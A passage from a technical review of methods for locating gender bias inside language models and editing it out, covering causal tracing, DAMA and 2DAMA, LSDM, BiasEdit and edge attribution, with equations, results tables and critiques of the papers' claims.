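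The experiment could detect some effects. When Alam instead switched off heads that scored high only on fair answers, 8 answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama changed from fair to unfair, and none changed the other way. But he chose the heads with 60 questions, whereas Han and colleagues used 2,516, and he ran compressed versions of the models. These differences may partly explain the failure, as he acknowledges. The failure also doesn't show that every method of choosing heads fails, since mediation analysis swaps activations and measures the effect, while DiffHeads only scores what heads do during different answers.

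*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) shows that those two kinds of evidence can differ widely. D'Souza trained a probe on the outputs of the attention heads to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones, and it was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. He then ranked the heads, and the individual coordinates of the most influential heads' outputs, by how much they contributed to the probe's accuracy. Removing about 5% of the coordinates reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But when he set the top-ranked coordinates to zero inside the models, the StereoSet score across all categories fell only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

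D'Souza attributes this to the same information reaching the prediction by other routes. A probe trained on GPT-2's word embeddings alone, before any attention head has acted, was also right 73% of the time. Later heads and MLPs can still get the stereotype from the embeddings after the chosen coordinates are removed.

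## Editing the weights of the layers found

Other methods permanently change the weights of feed-forward layers and leave the attention heads unchanged. They adapt model editing, which changes single facts stored in a trained model, such as who conducts the Berlin Philharmonic. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that store such a fact, then changed the weights there. Later researchers applied the same approach to gender bias.

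### Causal tracing in three runs

Causal tracing runs the model on the same sentence three times, for example on "The nurse laughed because".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save the output of every component at every word.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of "nurse", so that the model can no longer tell which occupation the sentence mentions.
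3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved output of one component at one word, then let the rest of the computation run.

They repeat the restored run for each layer and word. A component matters if restoring it alone brings back much of the original prediction. In an example from Limisiewicz and colleagues, LLaMA 7B gives "she" a probability of 39% and "he" 4% after this prompt, a gap of 35 points. Suppose the noise changes both probabilities to 12%, and restoring one feed-forward output raises "she" to 16% and lowers "he" to 10% (percentages invented for illustration). Restoring that output brings back 6 of the 35 points.

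Limisiewicz and colleagues used noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the occupations' embeddings. Less noise left some of the stereotype in place, and they feared that more would also hide that the sentence is about a person.

Mediation analysis compares "nurse" with "man", so it mixes the stereotype with factual gender. Causal tracing avoids this problem because the values it restores come from "nurse". But it also adds noise to the word's embedding, and the noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any real word, so the model may respond to it differently than it does to ordinary text.

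Limisiewicz and colleagues combined tracing with their regression by fitting it again after restoring each component. This gave every combination of layer and word position a stereotype coefficient and a factual coefficient. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, the fit was best for feed-forward layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. The researchers chose to edit the mid-upper layers because these seemed to carry less factual gender, and because they expected an edit there to work better for occupations it had not been designed for. The last layers had slightly negative coefficients, so they seem to counter the stereotype.

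In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on 1,000 biased sentences. They describe adding noise to every word, not just the occupation. They measured the absolute gap between "he" and "she", which the noise reduced by an average of 23 points in GPT-2 XL and 35 in GPT-J. Restoring a single feed-forward or attention layer had little effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The gap recovered most when they restored the lowest feed-forward layers at the occupation or the highest attention layers at the last word. In GPT-2 XL, some high feed-forward layers also contributed.

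They then restored the whole vector at a word while holding the feed-forward layers at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the vector now had little effect in a low layer but still had an effect in a high layer. They concluded that the low feed-forward layers add gender information to the occupation word, and that attention later carries it to the end of the sentence.

Both studies found strong effects in the low feed-forward layers at the occupation word, but only Cai and colleagues edited those layers. This difference helps explain how the two edits behave on new occupations.

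### DAMA: finding the gender directions

Limisiewicz and colleagues' method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), changes the last step of a feed-forward layer. This step multiplies the expanded vector *u* by a matrix *W* to get an output of the original size, *Wu*. Geva and colleagues suggest that *W* works like a memory, in which *u* is a key and *Wu* is the value stored under it. DAMA is meant to break the link between stereotypical keys and gendered values.

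To collect keys, the researchers run prompts about occupations through the model and save *u* at the last word. To collect values, they search for an output vector *z* that would make the model predict a particular pronoun *o*, which is "he", "she" or "they":

*v*ₒ = the *z* that minimizes −log *P*(*o* | *z*) + *λ*₁ · KL + *λ*₂ · ‖*z*‖²

The first term rewards a high probability for the pronoun. The KL divergence penalizes changes to the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, and the last term keeps the vector small. The search takes 20 steps of gradient descent and doesn't change the model's weights. For each prompt, the researchers subtract the average of the three values, leaving only what distinguishes the pronouns.

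Next, they use partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the directions in the layer's output most closely related to these gendered values. In LLaMA 7B they keep 256 directions out of 4,096.

After the subtraction, the three values for a prompt add up to zero, and all three are paired with the same key. A linear regression done exactly as the paper describes would therefore show no relationship between keys and values, so the program presumably pairs or centres the vectors slightly differently.

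### DAMA: removing the directions with a projection

Let the columns of a matrix *B* be the chosen directions, and let *x* = *Wu* be the layer's output. The part of *x* that lies along these directions is some combination of the columns, *Bc*. To find it, choose the coefficients *c* that bring *Bc* as close as possible to *x*, by minimizing ‖*x* − *Bc*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

*B*ᵀ(*x* − *Bc*) = 0, so *c* = (*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*x*

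Subtracting *Bc* from *x* leaves

*x*′ = *x* − *B*(*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*x* = *Px*, where *P* = *I* − *B*(*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ

For example, if the output is *x* = (0.6, 0.2) and the single direction to remove is *b* = (1, 1), then *c* = 0.8/2 = 0.4. The part along *b* is (0.4, 0.4), and removing it leaves (0.2, −0.2), which is at right angles to *b*. Likewise, *B*ᵀ*Px* is always zero, so nothing is left along any removed direction.

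Since *P*(*Wu*) = (*PW*)*u*, the researchers can multiply the two matrices once and store *PW* in place of *W*. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original. Jahan's method for attention heads removes directions in much the same way, but it does so while the models are running, which made them slower.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also prove that the projection is the best choice under certain assumptions. Suppose we want a matrix that maps each key *u* as closely as possible to its value *v*, but whose outputs have no part along the gender directions. Split *v* into a part inside the gender directions, *v*_in, and a part at right angles to them, *v*_out. By Pythagoras' theorem,

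‖*Wu* − *v*‖² = ‖*Wu* − *v*_out‖² + ‖*v*_in‖²

The second term doesn't depend on *W*, so the best matrix is the one that maps keys to *v*_out. If the original *W* was already the best fit to the original values, this matrix is *PW*. The researchers assume that training had made *W* such a fit.

The projection removes the same 256 directions from the layer's output for every input, including text that has nothing to do with occupations. If the model also uses those directions for factual gender or anything else, the edit removes that information too. Their conclusion that the projection breaks the link between stereotypes and pronouns without affecting the layer's other associations therefore goes further than the proof supports. The proof also covers only one layer at a time, so the running vector can still carry gender information that other layers have added.

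### How well DAMA works

In LLaMA 7B, the researchers edited layers 21 to 29, one after another. They constructed the edit using four fifths of the occupations without a factual gender, and tested it on the remaining fifth and on all words with a factual gender. The test used new occupations in the same sentence templates.

They compared DAMA with two other methods on the same nine layers. MEMIT, a model editing method by Meng and colleagues, changes many facts at once. LoRA is a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that adds the product of two small trained matrices to each weight matrix. They used both to try to make the model predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each prompt. In the table, *a*ₛ is the stereotype coefficient, *a*_f the factual coefficient and *b* the general lean towards "he". Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia articles.

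| Model | *a*ₛ | *a*_f | *b* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.072 | 26.1 |
| with MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 0.071 | 26.1 |
| with LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | −0.040 | 51.1 |
| with DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | −0.006 | 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.070 | 19.8 |
| with DAMA | 0.148 | 0.222 | 0.059 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 | 0.343 | 0.092 | 20.5 |
| with DAMA | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.059 | 19.6 |
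| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.095 | 19.5 |
| with DAMA | 0.185 | 0.251 | 0.100 | 20.1 |

DAMA removed the effect of the stereotype from LLaMA 7B almost completely by this measure, and runs with five random seeds gave nearly the same coefficients. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39% to 5%, and that of "he" rose from 4% to 5%. Much of the bias on WinoBias and StereoSet remained. Perplexity rose by 11%, and accuracy on four sets of questions changed by no more than one point.

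The edit also removed 88% of the effect of factual gender. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. The researchers had tried to protect this knowledge by leaving words such as "boy" out of the data for the edit, but that wasn't enough. The directions that connect "nurse" to "she" must largely be the ones that connect "boy" to "he", at least in these layers. This is stronger evidence that factual and stereotypical gender overlap than the single neuron Yu and Ananiadou found.

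The pattern is the same in the larger models. DAMA reduced the stereotype coefficient by 45% at 13B, 60% at 30B and 26% at 65B, and the factual coefficient by 37%, 50% and 21%. In all four models, the percentage reduction in the factual coefficient was between 80% and 86% of that in the stereotype coefficient. A stronger edit therefore removes more of both the stereotype and factual gender, with the stereotype reduced only slightly more.

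DAMA had its weakest result on LLaMA 65B. About three quarters of the stereotype coefficient remained, the lean towards "he" rose slightly, and accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%. The researchers made only a coarse search for the best number of layers and directions in the larger models, so better settings might exist. Still, the 65B result is a reason not to treat the near-complete removal in the 7B model as typical of DAMA.

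LoRA was more selective than DAMA. It reduced the stereotype coefficient by 39% and the factual one by only 18%, but it nearly doubled perplexity, so the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. MEMIT had little effect on any of the measures. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that MEMIT changes what the model associates with the occupations in the edit, and that the change does not carry over to new ones.

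### Trying to keep factual gender

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), a follow-up to DAMA by the same researchers, presents 2DAMA, a method that searches for both factual gender and gender stereotypes and is meant to remove only the stereotypes.

They first replace partial least squares with LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues for removing a concept from a set of vectors. Let *X* be a vector from the model and *Z* the concept. LEACE finds the matrix *P* that changes *X* as little as possible while making *PX* completely uncorrelated with *Z*:

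minimize the average of ‖*PX* − *X*‖², subject to Cov(*PX*, *Z*) = 0

The solution first rescales *X* so that all directions vary equally and independently, then removes the directions correlated with *Z*, and finally reverses the rescaling. It doesn't require choosing the number of directions to remove beforehand, whereas DAMA needed a fixed number such as 256.

If the stereotype and factual gender occupied directions at right angles to each other, removing the stereotype this way would leave the correlation with factual gender untouched. The researchers prove this but consider the condition unlikely to hold in a real model. In practice, they collect vectors for 219 stereotyped occupations and for 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". They then find the directions related to either kind of gender, and measure how strongly each direction is related to each kind. 2DAMA keeps a direction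 if its relation to the stereotype is weak enough compared with its relation to factual gender, and removes the others. A threshold, *t*, sets the limit. The main experiments use *t* = 0.05, which favours removing the stereotype. (One passage of the paper states the rule the other way round, but its results fit this version.)

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender is concentrated in a few directions, each strongly related to it, while the stereotype is spread thinly over hundreds. In layer 26, 2DAMA removed 712 directions and kept 12. This erased 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender. Across the 12 edited layers, the method removed between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender. So the two are partly separable, but more than half of the factual signal lies in directions that the method can't keep without also keeping too much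 of the stereotype.

| Model | *a*ₛ (original / DAMA / 2DAMA) | *a*_f (original / DAMA / 2DAMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.144 / 0.128 | 0.311 / 0.205 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.099 / 0.119 | 0.322 / 0.160 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.069 / 0.140 | 0.333 / 0.090 / 0.209 |

2DAMA kept between 60% and 64% of the factual coefficient and about half of the stereotype coefficient. In Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, it kept clearly more factual gender than DAMA did, but it also left more of the stereotype, so part of the apparent gain comes from a weaker edit. 2DAMA was also more selective in both models. The ratio of the proportional loss of factual gender to that of the stereotype fell from 85% under DAMA to 70% under 2DAMA in Llama 2 13B, and from 99% to 80% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio didn't change, and DAMA kept more factual gender (0.205 against 0.187).

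Plain DAMA also reduced the stereotype coefficient much less in Llama 2 7B than in the original LLaMA 7B. The coefficient started at almost the same value in both models, and the researchers edited nine layers in each, but it fell to 0.144 in Llama 2 7B and to about zero in LLaMA 7B. DAMA removed the effect of the stereotype completely in only one of the seven models in the two papers, and removed at most about three quarters of it in the others.

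2DAMA reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on WinoBias from 33.6 to 22.9 points in Llama 2 7B, from 35.0 to 27.0 in Llama 2 13B, and from 36.8 to 18.7 in Llama 3 8B. Plain DAMA reduced the gap slightly more in the 13B model and less in the other two. 2DAMA lowered accuracy on ARC by at most 3.6 points, and raised perplexity by 11% in Llama 2 7B but only 1% in the 13B model. Limisiewicz and colleagues don't give a perplexity for Llama 3 because its different vocabulary makes the figure hard to compare.

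They also edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2 13B. Translating "the doctor" into German requires choosing between "der Arzt" (male) and "die Ärztin" (female). They tested the model on WinoMT, which checks whether the translation gives each person the gender that the rest of the English sentence implies. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 30.5 to 22.6 points in German and from 26.3 to 18.0 in Czech. (Another table gives 14.4 for German, apparently under the same settings.) But the gap between male and female people in Czech grew from 2.1 to 14.6 points. Raising the threshold to 1, which keeps more factual gender, reduced this gap to 7.2 but weakened the effect on the stereotype. The quality of translations from English into both languages also fell slightly.

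### LSDM: new values for occupation words

Cai and colleagues edit the low feed-forward layers, where their tracing suggested that gender information is combined with the occupation word. Their method, LSDM (Least Square Debias Method), adapts the equations of MEMIT. Like DAMA, it treats the layer's output matrix as a memory, but it computes new values for particular keys instead of removing directions from every output.

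The researchers took 299 occupations from Vig and colleagues' list and had the model generate sentences starting with each one, such as "The nurse". For each occupation, they kept the 20 sentences in which the model's predictions were most skewed toward one pronoun, for a total of 5,980. In each sentence, the key is the input to the output matrix at the last token of the occupation.

They search for a target value, which is an output vector that would make the model give "he" and "she" equal probabilities without changing their sum or the probability of any other word. If "she" has 30% and "he" 10%, the vector would make each 20%.

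Let the columns of *E* be the keys for occupations and those of *V*\* the target values. Let the columns of *K* be keys from ordinary text, which the original matrix *W*₀ maps to *W*₀*K*. LSDM looks for the matrix *W* that minimizes

‖*WE* − *V*\*‖² + ‖*WK* − *W*₀*K*‖²

The first term is small if occupations get their new values, and the second if all other text keeps its old ones. Write *W* = *W*₀ + Δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

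(*W*₀*E* + Δ*E* − *V*\*)*E*ᵀ + Δ*KK*ᵀ = 0

and solving for the change Δ gives

Δ = (*V*\* − *W*₀*E*) *E*ᵀ (*EE*ᵀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

The factor *V*\* − *W*₀*E* is the difference between the values the researchers want and those the layer now produces. The inverse at the end makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For example, if a layer has a single weight of 2, an occupation key of 1 and a target value of 1, and *KK*ᵀ is 3, then Δ = (1 − 2)/(1 + 3) = −0.25, so the output for the occupation moves a quarter of the way to its target. If *KK*ᵀ is 0.1, it moves 91% of the way. Cai and colleagues estimate *KK*ᵀ from Wikipedia, since they don't have the models' training data.

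They spread the correction over layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the correction, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes all that is left. They used the same six layers in all five models they edited, although they had traced only GPT-J. In three of the models, the same edit worked less well in higher layers.

### LSDM against fine-tuning

For comparison, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 5,980 sentences with the same target of equal probabilities. In a second comparison, which they call counterfactual data augmentation, the target swapped the probabilities of "he" and "she". All three methods changed the same number of parameters.

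The table gives average results on Professions. The gap is the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", and the sum is their total, both in percentage points. A good method should reduce the gap and leave the sum unchanged.

| Model | Gap (original / LSDM / fine-tuned / CDA) | Sum (original / LSDM / fine-tuned / CDA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 23.4 / 7.5 / 10.2 / 13.6 | 36.0 / 35.7 / 43.0 / 47.1 |
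| LLaMA 7B | 24.0 / 5.7 / 8.6 / 11.5 | 32.2 / 23.4 / 31.9 / 33.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.5 / 9.8 / 9.9 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 34.9 / 37.5 / 41.3 |
| Baichuan 7B | 21.1 / 6.4 / 14.8 / 17.8 | 33.6 / 31.4 / 40.9 / 30.9 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 27.8 / 10.6 / 12.8 / 13.6 | 40.6 / 39.0 / 41.3 / 41.6 |

LSDM reduced the gap most in every model, though fine-tuning did almost as well in LLaMA 13B. Across Professions and the researchers' versions of WinoBias and Winogender, LSDM beat fine-tuning in 14 of 15 comparisons. The paper gives the average reduction as 71.4% for LSDM and 40.6% for fine-tuning. Those figures don't match its table, where the 15 results average about 59% and 44%, so LSDM's lead is about half what the paper states.

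The comparison with counterfactual data augmentation is unfair because the training target contained only the swapped probabilities, without the original ones to balance them. A model that learned this target perfectly would prefer "he" after "nurse" as strongly as it had preferred "she", so the absolute gap would be unchanged. The baseline reduced the gap only because the model did not fully learn the target.

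LSDM damaged GPT-J much less than fine-tuning did. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-J's accuracy was 69.1% originally, 68.6% after LSDM and 42.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered LLaMA 7B's accuracy on the same test by only one point, from 73.3% to 72.3%. Fine-tuning on these sentences therefore does not always cause large losses, and other training settings might have reduced the loss in GPT-J.

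In LLaMA 7B, LSDM also lowered the sum of the two pronouns' probabilities from 32.2% to 23.4%, although its target was meant to preserve the sum. A lower sum narrows the gap between the pronouns even if their ratio stays the same, but this explains only part of the improvement, because the gap also fell from about 75% of the sum to 24%.

The more serious weakness is that the Professions test uses the same 299 occupations as the edit, though in new sentence templates. Cai and colleagues also tested ten occupations that were not part of the edit, which they describe as neutral although the models still preferred one pronoun after them. For these occupations, the gap fell by only about a third, for example from 16.3 to 10.3 points in GPT-J. They acknowledge that LSDM works poorly for occupations outside its list. This fits Limisiewicz and colleagues' reason for avoiding the low layers, since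 they expected an edit higher up to carry over better to new occupations. Unlike LSDM's main results, DAMA's come from occupations that were not used in its edit.

LSDM's tests also can't show whether the edited model still gets factual gender right, such as "she" for an actress. Vig and colleagues left words such as "actress" out of their averages, but Cai and colleagues mention removing only the neutral occupations from the list. If "actress" stayed in, the edit pushed the model towards making "he" and "she" equally likely after it, and this mistake counted as an improvement because it reduced the absolute gap.

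### BiasEdit: a network that writes the edit

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small editor networks to produce the weight changes. An editor receives the gradient of a loss on a batch of sentence pairs, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". The gradient shows how each weight affects the difference between the sentences, and the editor turns it into a change to add to the weights.

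During training, the editor has to keep two losses small:

*L*_d = KL(*P*(stereotypical) ‖ *P*(anti-stereotypical)) + KL(*P*(anti-stereotypical) ‖ *P*(stereotypical))

*L*_r = KL(*P*_before(meaningless) ‖ *P*_after(meaningless))

The first loss, *L*_d, is zero when the edited model treats the two sentences alike. The second, *L*_r, penalizes any change in how the model treats StereoSet's meaningless option. The total loss is *L*_d + *λL*_r, with *λ* between 1 and 5. The editors are trained on StereoSet items about gender, race and religion together. Training them for gender alone in Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, took about five hours on one processor.

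Xu and colleagues also traced bias in GPT-2 medium with the three runs, adding noise to words such as "girls". The strongest effects were in the lower feed-forward layers. They instead edited one to three layers near the top, because edits at the bottom did more damage. BiasEdit is therefore only loosely targeted, since the tracing supported editing feed-forward layers but mostly identified different ones.

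The table shows the results for gender. The ideal is 50 for StereoSet's stereotype score and for CrowS-Pairs, and 100 for the language modelling score.

| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 | 61.5 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 | 63.5 → 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 | 65.6 → 49.7 |
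| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 | 62.5 → 52.4 |

The stereotype scores are close to ideal, but the language modelling scores fell by between 5 and 13 points. Xu and colleagues say the edits had little to no impact on the models' language abilities, which is hard to accept for Llama 3. After the edit, that model preferred the meaningless option in nearly 18% of cases, up from about 4%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, also fell from 70.0% to 65.2% (averaged over edits for all three kinds of bias), while the other models' accuracy fell much less.

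The second loss prevents far worse damage to language modelling. Without it, GPT-2 medium had a stereotype score of 52.6, but its language modelling score fell to about 41, below the 50 expected from random choices.

A bigger problem is that the editor computes each edit from a batch of the test pairs themselves. The researchers apply the edit, score the edited model on the same batch, and average the scores over all batches. The editor has never trained on these sentences, but its edits change the model's weights specifically to make the sentences in each pair equally probable. One of the paper's comparison models, which is trained on swapped text, is not adjusted to the test pairs in this way. The scores therefore show that BiasEdit can equalize the sentence pairs it is given, but they give little indication of how a single edited model would treat sentences that weren't used to compute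 its edit.

A test that replaced words such as "soft" with synonyms could have provided better evidence, but three of the four unedited models already scored between 48 and 53 for gender on this test, so there was little bias to remove. After the edit, GPT-2 medium and Gemma hardly changed, Llama 3 improved from 45.4 to 49.2, and Mistral became more stereotyped, going from 48.2 to 58.2.

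## Does it matter where the change is made?

Researchers have found gender bias in almost every part of the transformer, from the word embeddings to the last layers. If these findings really conflict, some of the fixes described so far changed the wrong parts.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, searched for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. A typical prompt is "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". Their bias measure *L* is the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words. An edge's score is

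| *L*(prompt, with this edge's value taken from a corrupted prompt) − *L*(prompt) |

The corrupted prompt uses "broadcaster" instead of "doctor" because the models showed the least gender preference after "broadcaster". The researchers estimated all the scores from gradients instead of testing every edge, which takes only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

The table sets their results beside those of the earlier studies. Some papers count layers from zero and others from one.

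| Study | Model | Parts examined | Word examined | Strongest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | Neurons in the hidden state | Occupation | Embedding and first layer |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention weights | Pronoun | Middle layers (4 and 5 of 12) |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Outputs of attention heads | Last word | Mostly the last four of 12 layers |
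| Liu and colleagues | BERT | Feed-forward neurons | Gap to fill | Top three of 12 layers |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Feed-forward layers | All | Layers 0–5 at the occupation and 18–25 at the last word, of 32 |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Feed-forward and attention layers | All | Low feed-forward layers at the occupation, high attention layers at the last word |
| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Edges | Whole prompt | Layers 2–6 |
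| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Edges | Whole prompt | Layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 |
| Chandna and colleagues | Llama 2 | Edges | Whole prompt | Layers 0–11, 30 and 31 |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Feed-forward neurons | Answer to a fill-in question | Layers 31 and 32 of 32 |

The results of Chandna and Gamboa also cover other kinds of bias, such as bias about nationality.

### Why the locations differ

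Most of the disagreement arises because the researchers intervened at different words. In "The nurse said that", the embedding of "that" contains nothing about the nurse. Replacing it with the embedding of "that" from "The man said that" changes nothing, because the two are identical. After the last layer, changing the vector at "nurse" has no effect on the next word either, because no later attention head can carry the change to "that". Effects at the occupation therefore have to fade towards the top of the model, while effects at the last word have to start at zero and grow. The same would be true of any other information about the subject of a sentence.

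Limisiewicz and Cai each examined both positions in the same model and found strong effects in the lower layers at the occupation word and in the upper layers at the last word. The studies that covered only one position probably describe different parts of the same pathway, so their results don't conflict.

Vig found heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, while Chintam found them near the top. Both examined the last word of the prompt, so word position doesn't explain the difference. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the dataset does. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", a head has to help choose between two people. A Professions prompt mentions only one person, and the heads have to bring information about that person to the end of the sentence. Low feed-forward layers may first need to add that information to the occupation word, which would explain why the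 heads that collect it come later. But Vig swapped only attention weights, while Chintam swapped each head's whole output, so either the dataset or the type of swap could be the reason.

How the input is corrupted also matters. Replacing the occupation with "man" or "woman" introduces factual gender, which adding noise avoids. But Cai added noise to every word, which hides the sentence's grammar as well as the occupation. Restoring a component at the last word might then widen the gap between "he" and "she" simply because the model again assigns a high probability to a pronoun coming next. This could exaggerate the importance of the upper attention layers in Cai's results.

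Chandna and colleagues compared two corruptions, replacing the occupation with either "broadcaster" or the meaningless "xyz". They measured how far the bias score moved when the model used only the selected edges, and concluded that the choice made little difference. Some of their figures don't support this. For Llama 2 on prompts that lean female, the score moved by 0.84 with "xyz" and 0.13 with "broadcaster". The comparison also doesn't show whether the two corruptions select the same edges.

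The top edges for gender overlapped substantially between two prompts, the one about a mistake and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". For nationality, adding "As expected," to the start of a prompt left very little overlap. The gender result is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the two prompts have the same structure and differ in only two words.

Some of the differences come from the models themselves. Chandna used the same method and prompts on three models and found the important edges in different layers. So it is risky to trace one model and edit the same layer numbers in another, as Cai did.

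Chandna's results also show how loosely researchers can use the word "localized". Reducing the bias score by 90% required corrupting about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 large, which the paper describes as "a few edges". Each layer the paper lists is supposed to contain more than 20% of the important edges. At most four layers could meet that condition, but the paper lists 14 for Llama 2.

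Giving 400 to 3,000 of the top-scoring edges their corrupted values while the model was running reduced gender bias by 20% to 29% in GPT-2 small and Llama 2. In GPT-2 large, it reduced bias by only 1% to 3%, and performance at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell by 6% to 10%. An edge with a high score is therefore not always a good place to make a fix.

### Tracing and editing facts

The most direct test of whether tracing helps choose a layer comes from research on editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J already got right through its feed-forward layers. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes one layer. They repeated the edit at nine layers and checked whether it worked better where tracing had found the fact.

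They measured tracing as the fraction of the original probability that restoring part of the model brings back:

tracing effect = [*p*(restored) − *p*(noised)] / [*p*(clean) − *p*(noised)]

For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.001 when noise hides the subject. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.2 (an invented number), the tracing effect would be about 0.22. The researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time and used the largest effect at any word.

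They measured the success of an edit as the fraction of the possible increase in the probability of the false answer:

rewrite score = [*p*(false, after) − *p*(false, before)] / [1 − *p*(false, before)]

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to change there (a correlation of −0.13), and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. Across all layers and facts, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%. Once the edited layer was known, knowing where a fact was stored therefore added almost nothing to predictions of how well the edit would work.

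However, ROME left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Further experiments are more convincing because their results varied more. The researchers tried three other ways of editing, including fine-tuning one or five layers, and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with a different method of localization.

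Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer even though noise hid the subject. This goal is closest to what tracing does, but it has little practical use. Even for this goal, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. Tracing shows where information is during normal processing, but not where a change would work best. They still see some use in tracing, since it helped to show that the feed-forward layers matter at the last word of the subject, where editing works better on average than elsewhere.

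Erasing a fact is probably the closest of these tasks to reducing a stereotype, and tracing was no more helpful for it than for the others. But a stereotype affects many occupations and can be weak or strong, whereas these experiments changed one fact at a time. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to models larger than GPT-J.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. It searches for the best possible edit to the output of each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads, editing one head at a time to change the model's truthfulness. Five worked as well as the heads that localization had identified, although a probe could not detect truthfulness accurately from any of the five. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour depends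 on that particular location.

### Low, middle and high layers

The strongest evidence that location matters for gender bias comes from LSDM. Cai and colleagues repeated their edit in the middle and high layers of three models, changing six layers each time. The table shows the average gap between "he" and "she" in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Unedited | Low layers | Middle layers | High layers |
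|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Winogender | 12.3 | 5.2 | 13.6 | 21.0 |
| | WinoBias | 19.9 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| | Professions | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Winogender | 11.3 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| | WinoBias | 19.2 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| | Professions | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | Winogender | 13.0 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 23.7 |
| | WinoBias | 19.2 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 29.2 |
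| | Professions | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Changing the low layers gave the smallest gap in all nine comparisons, often by a large margin. Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation of their tracing. The evidence for choosing particular attention heads is much less clear, since retraining the located heads beat retraining random ones on CrowS-Pairs but not on WinoBias.

But the results for the high layers suggest another explanation, which is that the edit itself failed. Its target was equal probabilities for the two pronouns, yet it widened the gap on Winogender and WinoBias in all three models, and almost doubled it on Winogender in two of them. If the high layers had nothing to do with gender bias, editing them should have left the gap about the same.

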